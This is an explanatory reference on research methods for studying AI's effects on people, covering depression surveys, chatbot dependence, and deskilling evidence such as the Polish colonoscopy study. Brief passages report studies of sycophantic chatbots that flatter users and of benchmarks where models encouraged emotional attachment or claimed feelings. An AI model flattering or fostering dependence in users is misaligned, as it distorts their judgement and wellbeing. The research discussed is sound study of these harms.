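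*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a case in which older people vaccinated against flu went into hospital less often during the flu season than unvaccinated people. The gap was almost the same before the season, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent. The likely explanation is that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, which would have made the vaccine look more effective than it was.

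For accountants who use a chatbot to reconcile accounts, a test of counting warehouse stock could serve as a negative control. The chatbot can't count the boxes, so using it should not reduce their practice at counting. But accountants who are exhausted or losing interest in their work would probably do worse at both tasks. If heavy users got worse at reconciling accounts but not at counting stock, exhaustion or loss of interest would be a less likely explanation.

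Suppose instead that heavy users' scores fell 6 points more than light users' in reconciling accounts and 4 points more in counting stock. Subtracting 4 from 6 gives an estimated effect of 2 points, which is correct only if the hidden cause lowered both scores equally. *A reevaluation of selected mortality risks in the updated NCI/NIOSH acrylonitrile cohort*, a study of chemical workers, used COPD in a similar way to correct its estimates for smoking. It acknowledges that the method needs strong assumptions that the data can't verify.

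Researchers can also use a *negative control exposure*, one that should not affect the outcome. For example, planning holidays with a chatbot shouldn't make an accountant worse at bookkeeping. If accountants who use AI only for leisure also lose bookkeeping skill, traits common among people who like AI are a more plausible cause than lost practice.

A negative control that shows no effect does not prove a study is sound. According to *Negative controls*, a separate paper on the method's pitfalls, two opposite biases can cancel out. The paper adds that an unexpected effect may come from measurement error or the way people entered the study rather than from a hidden trait. Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what counts as no effect. For the stock test, that might be any gap of less than 1 point.

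With enough negative controls, researchers can estimate how far bias typically shifts their results and adjust their confidence intervals for it. The paper that introduced this method used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another. A study that tests three skills has too few, but a school system's marks in dozens of subjects might be enough.

### Two studies of AI and depression

Two studies by the same American research team had different results about AI and depression. Both used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27, where 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

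*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* is a *cross-sectional* study, meaning it measured AI use and symptoms at the same time. Of daily AI users, 32% had at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area, daily users had about 30% higher odds of it (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Starting from 26%, that odds ratio gives about 31%, a relative risk of 1.2, which means about 20% more people, not 30%.

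A hidden trait could easily produce this result. The researchers could not rule out that daily AI users and other people differed in earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Suppose such a diagnosis triples a person's risk of being depressed now, and that 34% of daily users have one, compared with 20% of other people. The bias formula then gives a false relative risk of (1 + 0.34 × 2) ÷ (1 + 0.20 × 2) = 1.2, which would account for the whole association. The three input figures are invented, but none is implausible.

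Another reason for doubt is that, among daily users, heavier use did not go with more symptoms. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The researchers also say their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI.

In the second study, Perlis and colleagues used *target trial emulation*. Researchers who use this method plan a randomised trial that would answer their question, then follow that plan as closely as possible with data from people who chose for themselves rather than being assigned at random. Perlis and colleagues recorded how often people used AI at the start of the study, then compared later changes in depression between frequent users and others.

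| | Cross-sectional survey | Emulated trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | April to May 2025 | June 2024 to January 2025 |
| Frequent use | At least once a day | At least several times a week |
| People | 20,847 | 19,099 at the start, 3,109 with follow-up |
| Difference measured | Symptoms at the same time as use | Change in symptoms after the first survey |
| PHQ-9 difference for frequent users | 1.08 points higher (once a day) or 0.86 higher (more often) than people who never used AI | −0.18 (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59) |

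Perlis and colleagues found no significant effect of frequent AI use on depression. They concluded that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. This is a reasonable reading. If depressed people were already more likely to use AI, and using it didn't make them worse, researchers would find more depression among users in a single survey, but no difference in how users' and non-users' depression later changed.

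Late enrolment could also produce this pair of results. If AI had made frequent users more depressed before the first survey and then had no further effect, their depression scores would have started higher and then changed no more than other people's. The two studies can't separate these explanations, because neither measured people before they began using AI.

The emulated trial was also short, with less than seven months between the first and last surveys, and most participants did not return. If frequent users made up 15% of those who returned, as they had at the start, they numbered only about 470. The section "When a finding is a warning and when a null result reassures" considers how much harm such a result can exclude.

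Both studies also combined very different kinds of use in their main measure. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between how often students used AI and depressive symptoms. But students who used it to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. Students' reasons for using AI may explain some of these differences. A lonely student might turn to a chatbot for company, and a student stressed about a deadline might ask it for help with an essay, so the loneliness or stress could come before the AI use.

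### Compared with what?

Even a perfect randomised trial can't show whether chatbots are harmful in general, because the answer depends on what people would otherwise have done. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that researchers should always ask "Compared to what?"

Tappin's examples include an experiment that assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 and talking to a stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot was therefore helpful compared with a video and no better than a stranger, and it might look harmful compared with seeing friends, which the experiment did not test.

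The choice of comparison can also make a chatbot look worse. Tappin describes experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter or agree with their users. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to apologise than those who used a non-sycophantic one. But in one experiment, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Without a chatbot, few people would have taken their problem to someone so hostile, and a sympathetic friend might have flattered them as much as the sycophantic chatbot did.

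The effect of AI on skills also depends on what it replaces. A student who has a chatbot write an essay loses practice if they would otherwise have written it alone, but perhaps not if they would have copied a friend's. An employee who would have delegated a report to an assistant also loses little by delegating it to an AI. Researchers could find out which activities AI replaces by asking people to keep time diaries before and after they start using it.

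The alternatives to using AI may change as AI spreads. Tappin suggests that once everyone has a chatbot, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to one. A study that compares individual users with non-users would miss this form of ambient exposure because the friend is less available to both groups.

### A trial plan for dependence

People who never use chatbots can't be dependent on them, so comparing rates of chatbot dependence between users and non-users would always make chatbots look bad. But some non-users may be dependent on games or social media instead. A fairer comparison would measure dependence on any digital product, because it would show whether chatbots add to overall dependence or replace one form of it with another.

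The table below gives a plan for such a trial and a way to imitate it. Its layout is similar to that of *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, an emulated trial of eating habits among older Australians, but the details are this reference's own proposal.

| Part of the plan | Ideal randomised trial | Imitation with cohort data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can join | Adults who have never used a chatbot for company or emotional support and are not dependent on any digital product | The same, based on surveys and chat logs |
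| What is compared | Emotional conversations with a chatbot at least five days a week, or only practical use of chatbots with that time free for anything else | People who begin the first pattern, and similar people who keep to the second |
| Assignment | Random | By choice, with adjustment for earlier loneliness, depression, age, living alone and past gaming or social media problems |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Month when a person begins emotional use, and the same month for the people compared with them |
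| Length | Two years, including anyone who stops | The same, with a survey every three months |
| Outcome | A failed attempt to cut down on any digital product, plus impairment at work, in study or in relationships, for at least 12 months | The same |
| Result | Difference between the groups in the share who become dependent | The same, with weights for people who change their use or drop out |

The plan classifies people by their chatbot use at the start and follows all of them. Counting only those who kept up heavy use for 12 months as heavy users would leave out anyone who had stopped because the chatbot was taking up too much of their life.

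The time diaries would show what people in the second group did instead. If most of them spent the extra time with friends, the trial would mainly compare using chatbots with seeing friends, and its result might not apply to people who have no one to spend time with.

### When distress is both a result and a cause

The plan can adjust for how distressed people were before they began using a chatbot, but the chatbot may then increase their distress, which may lead them to use it more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study in which Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Two surveys may be too few to detect effects in both directions. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* reports that studies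 of smartphone addiction with more survey rounds have found links with depression in both directions.

An invented example shows why ordinary adjustment fails here. In the first year, 1,000 people use a chatbot heavily and 1,000 similar people use it lightly. Half of the heavy users and a quarter of the light users become distressed. In the second year, 80% of the distressed people and 40% of the others use it heavily, regardless of how much they used it before. By the end, 30% of the distressed people and 10% of the others are dependent.

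Heavy use in the first year therefore makes more people distressed, which raises the share who become dependent from 15% to 20%. Use in the second year has no effect. But an analyst who ignored distress would find that 21% of the second year's heavy users were dependent, compared with 13% of its light users, and would wrongly blame use in that year.

Stratifying by distress would remove this false effect, but it would also remove the real one. Among equally distressed people, those who used the chatbot heavily in the first year are no more likely to be dependent than the rest. The analyst would conclude that AI had done no harm in either year.

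*Marginal structural models* solve this by giving people different weights instead of dividing them into groups. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the probability that someone equally distressed would have used AI as they did:

| Use in second year | Distressed | People | Weight | Weighted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy | Yes | 600 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 750 |
| Heavy | No | 500 | 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 | 1,250 |
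| Light | Yes | 150 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 750 |
| Light | No | 750 | 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 | 1,250 |

After weighting, distress is equally common among second-year heavy and light users, and 17.5% of each group are dependent, so the false effect is gone. The real effect remains, because 20% of first-year heavy users are still dependent, compared with 15% of first-year light users. In a longer study, researchers would calculate a weight for each period and multiply the weights.

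Radiation researchers face a similar problem with the healthy worker survivor effect. They sometimes deal with it by adjusting for length of employment, but Doi and Yoshinaga point out that length of employment can also be part of the outcome, so adjusting for it may introduce a new bias.

The weights work only if researchers have measured every important factor that affects both later use and the outcome. The study also needs enough people whose chatbot use is unusual for their circumstances. If 98% of distressed people used chatbots heavily, each of the few who didn't would have a weight of 50, and those few could determine the result.

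Researchers also have to measure distress before each change in use. An annual survey could miss someone who became distressed in March, began talking to a chatbot every night in April and felt better by December. Studies of skill would need similarly frequent tests, because lost skill, like distress, can lead to heavier use.

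## Learning from the introduction and withdrawal of AI at work

All these adjustments work only if researchers have measured why some people use AI more than others. They need to know much less about this when an employer gives everyone the tool on a set date, because the date doesn't depend on whether a particular worker is lonely, tired or losing interest in the job. Each worker's earlier results can serve as the comparison. Radiation researchers have a similar advantage when they study survivors of the atomic bombings, because a survivor's dose depended mostly on where they were when the bomb exploded.

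Outages and withdrawals are useful because they show what people can do without a tool after they have got used to it. Researchers also need a score from before the tool arrived, because a drop in performance when it disappears doesn't prove that anyone has lost a skill. Suppose a clerk scores 70 before getting an AI tool, 85 with it and 72 when it fails. The clerk's score drops by 13 points when the tool fails but is still 2 points higher than at the start.

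When a study relies on the date AI was introduced or withdrawn, anything else that changed at about the same time can look like an effect of AI. This is the main difficulty with the study of Polish endoscopists, the best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) took advantage of a randomised trial at four Polish centres. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the centres began using a tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the tool arrived with those the same doctors did on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first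 100 colonoscopies with the tool in place, to give doctors time to get used to it.

The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main outcome was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. On days without AI, it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

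Lost practice is an unlikely explanation for such a quick fall. In the second period, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies, or 47%, without AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also favour a behavioural explanation, that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. A lapse of attention might disappear within days of removing the tool, but the study did not retest the doctors later to check.

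### Objections to the study

Patients in the second period were younger than those in the first (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which should raise it. The paper's figures imply that the share of patients aged 60 or over fell by at least 4 percentage points. Detection was 21 points higher in that age group, so a 4-point fall would lower the overall rate by about 1 point. The extra men would raise it by about half a point. It is therefore unsurprising that adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69.

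Differences that the researchers could not measure are a bigger concern. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the reason for referral was unknown for 35% of patients before AI and 40% afterwards. Osmani pointed out that the number of diagnostic colonoscopies had nearly doubled, which might have left doctors tired or rushed, but their total workload may have risen much less because screening had stopped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations.

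The detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% from before the tool arrived. An earlier trial had found that this tool raised detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. Whatever lowered detection therefore seems to have affected days with AI too. This could have happened because doctors became less careful whether or not they were using AI, or because the patients changed.

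*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists further published objections, including the lack of data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Shorter times would suggest that doctors were rushing, but would not show whether AI or a busier schedule was the cause.

The secondary outcomes are not very strong evidence against a real loss of skill, though Margondai and colleagues also find the two hard to reconcile because these outcomes did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main outcome, but the estimate was less precise (P = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that the study could have missed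 a change of nearly half in either direction.

The results by centre raise a more serious doubt. The paper gives enough counts to work out all four:

| Centre | Before AI | AI-free days after its arrival | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
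| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, in which a result that was unusually high partly through luck tends to be lower next time. The same pattern appears among the doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

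The researchers argued in an interview with The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". In the paper, they use their regression to address the concern about patients, and they respond to the concern about other trends by noting that they kept both periods short.

They were more cautious in December 2025, when they replied to three letters in the journal. They described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. One of the letters, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), suggests that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande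 and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately.

### Why 1,443 colonoscopies are fewer than they seem

Two colonoscopies by the same doctor tell researchers less than two by different doctors, because a careful doctor tends to be careful both times. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

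design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of colonoscopies per doctor, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between doctors. The 19 Polish doctors did 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, so m is about 76. For ρ, we can borrow from a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Before they had AI, its 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in anywhere from 12% to 46% of their colonoscopies. Those counts give a ρ of roughly 0.03. Then:

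1 + 75 × 0.03 = 3.25

1,443 ÷ 3.25 ≈ 444

The 1,443 colonoscopies give about as much information on how often doctors like these find adenomas as 444 colonoscopies each done by a different doctor. More colonoscopies by the same 19 doctors would soon add little, because they can never give more information than 19 ÷ 0.03, or about 630, colonoscopies each done by a different doctor.

A before-and-after comparison suffers less than this, because the same doctors appear in both periods and their lasting differences largely cancel out. But some doctors may change more than others. If each does a similar number of procedures, then:

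variance of the average change = sampling variance + s² ÷ 19

where s is the standard deviation of the doctors' true changes. If every doctor changed by the same amount, s is zero and the published interval is right. If s is 5 percentage points, the interval runs from a fall of about 11 points to a fall of 1. If s is 10 points, it runs from a fall of 12.4 to a rise of 0.3, and the result is no longer statistically significant.

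Budzyń and colleagues' main test treated all the colonoscopies as independent. Their regression gave each doctor a separate baseline, which accounts for lasting differences between doctors but not for differences in how much they changed. Nobody has published a value for s, but the gap between the women's fall of 15.1 points and the men's of 2.9 suggests that it isn't zero.

### Later studies of the same skill

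The Norwegian study is the closest to a replication so far. Pedersen and colleagues followed the 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit corresponds to a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the study can't exclude a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

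Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Most of the apparent lasting gain comes from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three of the doctors with the lowest rates did 299 in the first period and only 56 in the last. If each doctor counts for the same share of the total in both periods, the final rate is about 30%, slightly lower than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues' model, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03 for the last period compared with the first.

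Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any loss may have been temporary. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI enough to lose skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian study also had no comparison group. Its less experienced doctors were still learning, and on average about 17 months passed between their first and last periods, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

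A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), describes a centre that put AI in half its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over the three years, and it improved among doctors who had started with high rates. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the study team included developers of the AI system.

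A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. But an invasive cancer is hard to overlook, so it seems at least as likely that the patients examined without AI were sicker. A constant difference between the groups would not hide a decline over time, but it would mean that the researchers had failed to match patients on something important.

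### When the tool fails or disappears

The best evidence that people can keep what they learn from AI comes from AI outages. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The agents' firm introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations, and the number of problems agents solved per hour rose by 15% on average. The gain was largest among newer and less skilled agents. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement.

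An outage is a useful test because nobody times it to suit the agents. It can still mislead if the same fault slows other software or causes a surge in complaints. It also shows only what people can do without the tool for a short time. Tsipursky notes that the study covers one kind of work in one firm, and that this evidence is suggestive.

These results are compatible with the Polish ones, because a new support agent has a lot to learn from good replies, while an endoscopist with 27 years' experience probably has little to learn from boxes on a screen. Tsipursky also suggests that agents learn because they can revise a proposed reply and see how the customer reacts. An average across all agents could hide a loss among the most skilled, so a study should report results for novices and experts separately.

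The accountants in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* are at the other extreme. The software had done their routine tasks for more than a decade, so lost practice is a convincing explanation for why they had forgotten how to do them. But the case study had no test scores from before the system arrived, and some of the apparent erosion could come from staff who joined later and never learned the skills. A company that withdraws a system also usually has to replace it, so unfamiliar software can add to the disruption.

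### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

None of these studies compares the unaided skill of workers who got AI with that of similar workers who never had the tool but were tested at the same times. With such a comparison group, researchers can subtract its change in skill from that of the workers who got AI, a method known as *difference-in-differences*.

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, provide four real numbers. The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, gave AI devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities between October 2022 and February 2023. Another 97 served as controls. These are their adenoma detection rates:

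| | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilities with AI | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| Facilities without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

4.2 − (−0.7) = 4.9

The estimated effect of having AI available is therefore a rise of 4.9 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption of *parallel trends*, which here means that detection in the 42 facilities would also have fallen by 0.7 points without the devices. That outcome cannot be observed, but random selection makes the assumption believable.

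Budzyń and colleagues suspected that many trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them use it on some patients and not on others, and may do worse without it than they used to. In the American study, AI raised detection even though the control facilities had not received the devices, so the benefit there can't come from doctors in the control group having lost skill through using the tool.

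But these figures measure detection with AI available, so they can't show whether doctors had become worse at working without it. Dominitz and colleagues say the risk of skill loss remains undetermined. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the data did not show which colonoscopies used AI, so researchers cannot identify those done without it. It also reports that the Veterans Health Administration has decided to buy devices for all its facilities, which will leave no comparison group for future studies.

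A comparison group could have changed the Polish result substantially. Suppose, as an invented example, that detection at similar Polish centres without AI had fallen from 27% to 23% over the same winter. The estimated effect of AI would be −6 − (−4) = −2 percentage points, and the other 4 points of the fall would be due to the season, the suspension of screening or something else that affected all centres.

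The assumption of parallel trends is less plausible when managers choose who gets AI first. If they choose hospitals where performance is already declining, the continued decline will look like an effect of AI. Researchers can check whether performance in the two groups changed in parallel over several earlier periods, though a new event could still affect one group more than the other. Similar starting levels also help. If detection rises by a tenth everywhere, it goes from 20% to 22% in one hospital and from 40% to 44% in another, and the two-point difference between these increases looks like an effect of AI.

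### A stronger study

Hospitals and firms often introduce software in stages, which gives researchers a comparison group for as long as some sites are waiting. The plan below is this reference's own proposal. Researchers would draw lots to divide hospitals into three waves and give the same doctors unaided tests throughout:

| Time of test | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 0 | No AI | No AI | No AI |
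| Month 6 | No AI (starts after the test) | No AI | No AI |
| Month 18 | One year of AI | No AI (starts after the test) | No AI |
| Month 30 | Two years of AI | One year of AI | No AI (starts after the test) |

The tests at months 0 and 6 would show whether the waves' scores were already diverging before anyone had AI. Doctors would look for growths in equivalent sets of recorded colonoscopies, so a change in patients could not affect the scores. Recordings don't test how well a doctor handles the colonoscope, so researchers would also measure detection in patients on AI-free days, along with the time taken to withdraw the colonoscope and the reasons for referral. An accounting firm could use the same timetable with a supervised test of reconciling accounts.

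After the test at month 30, a random half of the wave 1 doctors would practise without AI for a month, on a simulator or on extra AI-free days. All the wave 1 doctors would then take another test. If the doctors who had practised recovered and the others did not, the loss was real but reversible. If neither group recovered, a month of practice was not enough. Researchers could also pay for correct answers on part of every test, to check for low effort.

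Researchers should compare each wave only with hospitals still waiting for AI, because comparisons with hospitals already using it can hide harm. Suppose AI lowers scores by 3 points in the first year of use and by another 3 in the second. Between months 18 and 30, wave 2 loses 3 points in its first year of use, while wave 1 loses 3 more in its second. Comparing the two gives an effect of zero, even though AI is harming both. Some standard regressions for staggered rollouts include such comparisons automatically.

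The number of hospitals the study needs depends on how similar doctors' scores are within each hospital. Detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two groups takes about 390 people in each if their scores are independent. With 20 doctors per hospital and an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each wave then needs about 760 doctors, or 38 hospitals, so the three waves need 114 hospitals. Adjusting for doctors' scores on the first test would reduce this number. Researchers should also keep testing doctors who change jobs.

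The comparison ends when wave 3 gets the tool, so this study could measure the effect of at most two years of use. Detecting a loss that takes five years to appear would require some hospitals to wait five years for a tool that may help their patients, and few are likely to agree.

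## Which studies today's data can support

Because such long trials are hard to arrange, most studies of slow harm will have to rely on existing records. INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers, linked employers' dose records to death registries. Neither set of records alone could have shown that radiation caused cancer.

A similar study of AI needs a dose for each person and an outcome measured without the tool. It also needs people who use AI little or not at all, several years of follow-up, and *record linkage*, a way to match one person's dose to the same person's outcome. This table assesses the main sources on all five:

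| Source | Dose | Outcome | Non-users | Follow-up | Linkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies' logs | Detailed, for one company's products | Only what users type | None | Until the company or user deletes the logs | Only the company can do it |
| Public conversations | Messages, but not a person's total use | None | None | Little | None |
| Donated conversations | Detailed, for the services donated | Whatever researchers ask donors | None | Back to the start of the account | With consent |
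| National surveys | Coarse | Whatever the survey asks | Many | Often none, sometimes months | With consent |
| Employer records | Use of tools at work | Output, usually with AI | Few, where AI is widespread | While the person stays | Through the employer |
| Clinical quality registers | Often missing | Results of each procedure | Hospitals without the tool | Years | Through codes for doctors |
| School results | None | Supervised exams | Schools without the tool | Years | Through pupil records |
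| National health registers | None | Treated illness and death | Everyone is included | Decades | Through personal numbers, in some countries |

No data source in the table is complete. Those with the best dose data tend to lack outcome data, and vice versa, so joining two modest datasets will often be more useful than enlarging one.

### What companies' logs can show

AI companies have by far the most detailed records of use. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than four million conversations with Claude from December 2024 and January 2025, and matched them to a US government list of nearly 20,000 work tasks. People worked with the AI in 57% of the use, for example by learning from it or improving a draft together, and handed the task over in the other 43%.

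A study of lost skills needs roughly this distinction, but the same conversation can be a different dose for different people. Handa and colleagues point out that a question about nutrition might come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own meals. The dietitian may lose some practice when Claude answers, while the other person probably had no skill to lose. The analysis also left out business accounts, which people use for much of the work that could affect professional skills. It had no information on what people did with the answers, so it measured no outcomes, and it did not follow anyone over time.

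The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer, because it links about 9,700 people's survey answers to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. Of these, 68% said they learned more with AI, and the share was about the same among those who delegated most. Anthropic warns that these are self-assessments and that the data "do not rule out skill erosion". The sample excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so it had no non-users and probably few light users. Only 12% of respondents were women.

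A larger sample would not make up for a short study period. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. An Israeli lawyer who reviews contracts with AI asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" A long study could investigate that question, but interviews from a single week can't answer it.

A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, followed individuals for longer. It analysed more than 3 million conversations, collected 4,076 survey responses and, starting in late 2024, tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. For each person with enough days of use, the researchers estimated the trend in signs of emotional involvement, such as expressions of affection. These signs stayed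 level or declined for most people but increased for a small group.

The researchers knew too little about the users to tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives caused the increases. Their comparison group also used the voice mode. The declines could be another case of regression to the mean. People joined the heavy group on a day when they were among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages. For many, that day was probably unusually intense, so their later conversations might have been calmer even if they themselves hadn't changed.

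Researchers can still use logs to answer some questions about cause and effect. A company could randomly give users one of two versions of a chatbot and see which group asked for more finished answers. That would show how the design affects use, but researchers would need to measure an outcome outside the chat to find out whether the use does harm.

Dependence is a partial exception, since someone who closes an account three times and returns each time has probably tried to stop. But a person who disappears from the logs may have lost interest, switched to a rival product or died, and the logs would look the same in each case.

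### Public, donated and simulated conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies can use public collections of conversations. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, which contains 3.2 million prompts from anonymised ChatGPT conversations, for messages that tend to make chatbots flatter people, claim human feelings or encourage emotional attachment. They tested 26 models on 969 of these messages, two-thirds of them rewritten. Grok-3 broke the study's rules in 67.3% of checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke them in 13.8%.

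The test can't show whether anyone became dependent, because nobody can match an anonymised conversation to what later happened to the person. Scores like these could still help researchers decide which models' hours of use to analyse separately. They would be only a rough guide, since the main test rates a single reply to an opening message.

Simulated conversations are even further from evidence of harm. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had ten models talk to simulated users in 48,540 conversations. The models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for it. These results can help compare products, but simulated users have no later outcomes, such as exam results, for researchers to measure. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulations can't reveal risks that are absent from the models' training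 data.

Donated conversations are better suited to epidemiology, because researchers can ask the donors to take a test or fill in a questionnaire. But these datasets usually cover a few hundred people, and they leave out non-users, who have no conversations to donate.

### What surveys can add

Parikh and colleagues used the 2025 AmeriSpeak survey of 1,163 American adults to show what companies' data leave out. In the survey, 73% of adults without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. A simple comparison of users and non-users would therefore partly reflect differences in education.

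The survey included many light users and non-users, but it did not link AI use to any health outcome, and its data come from a single point in time. Adding a mood questionnaire would not have been enough. About 660 respondents used generative AI for a personal purpose and about 500 did not, though some of the 500 may use AI at work. If the respondents were a simple random sample, comparing the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, but would probably miss a much smaller one.

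AmeriSpeak draws on a standing panel, so researchers could survey the same people again. Parikh and colleagues think existing health surveys could add questions about AI at modest cost. Three good questions to start with would be how often a person uses AI, which tasks they hand over completely, and whether they use it for company. If surveys asked these every year alongside questions about health, the answers could support an emulated trial like the earlier one on depression. The result would be coarse, because an answer such as "several times a week" covers very different doses.

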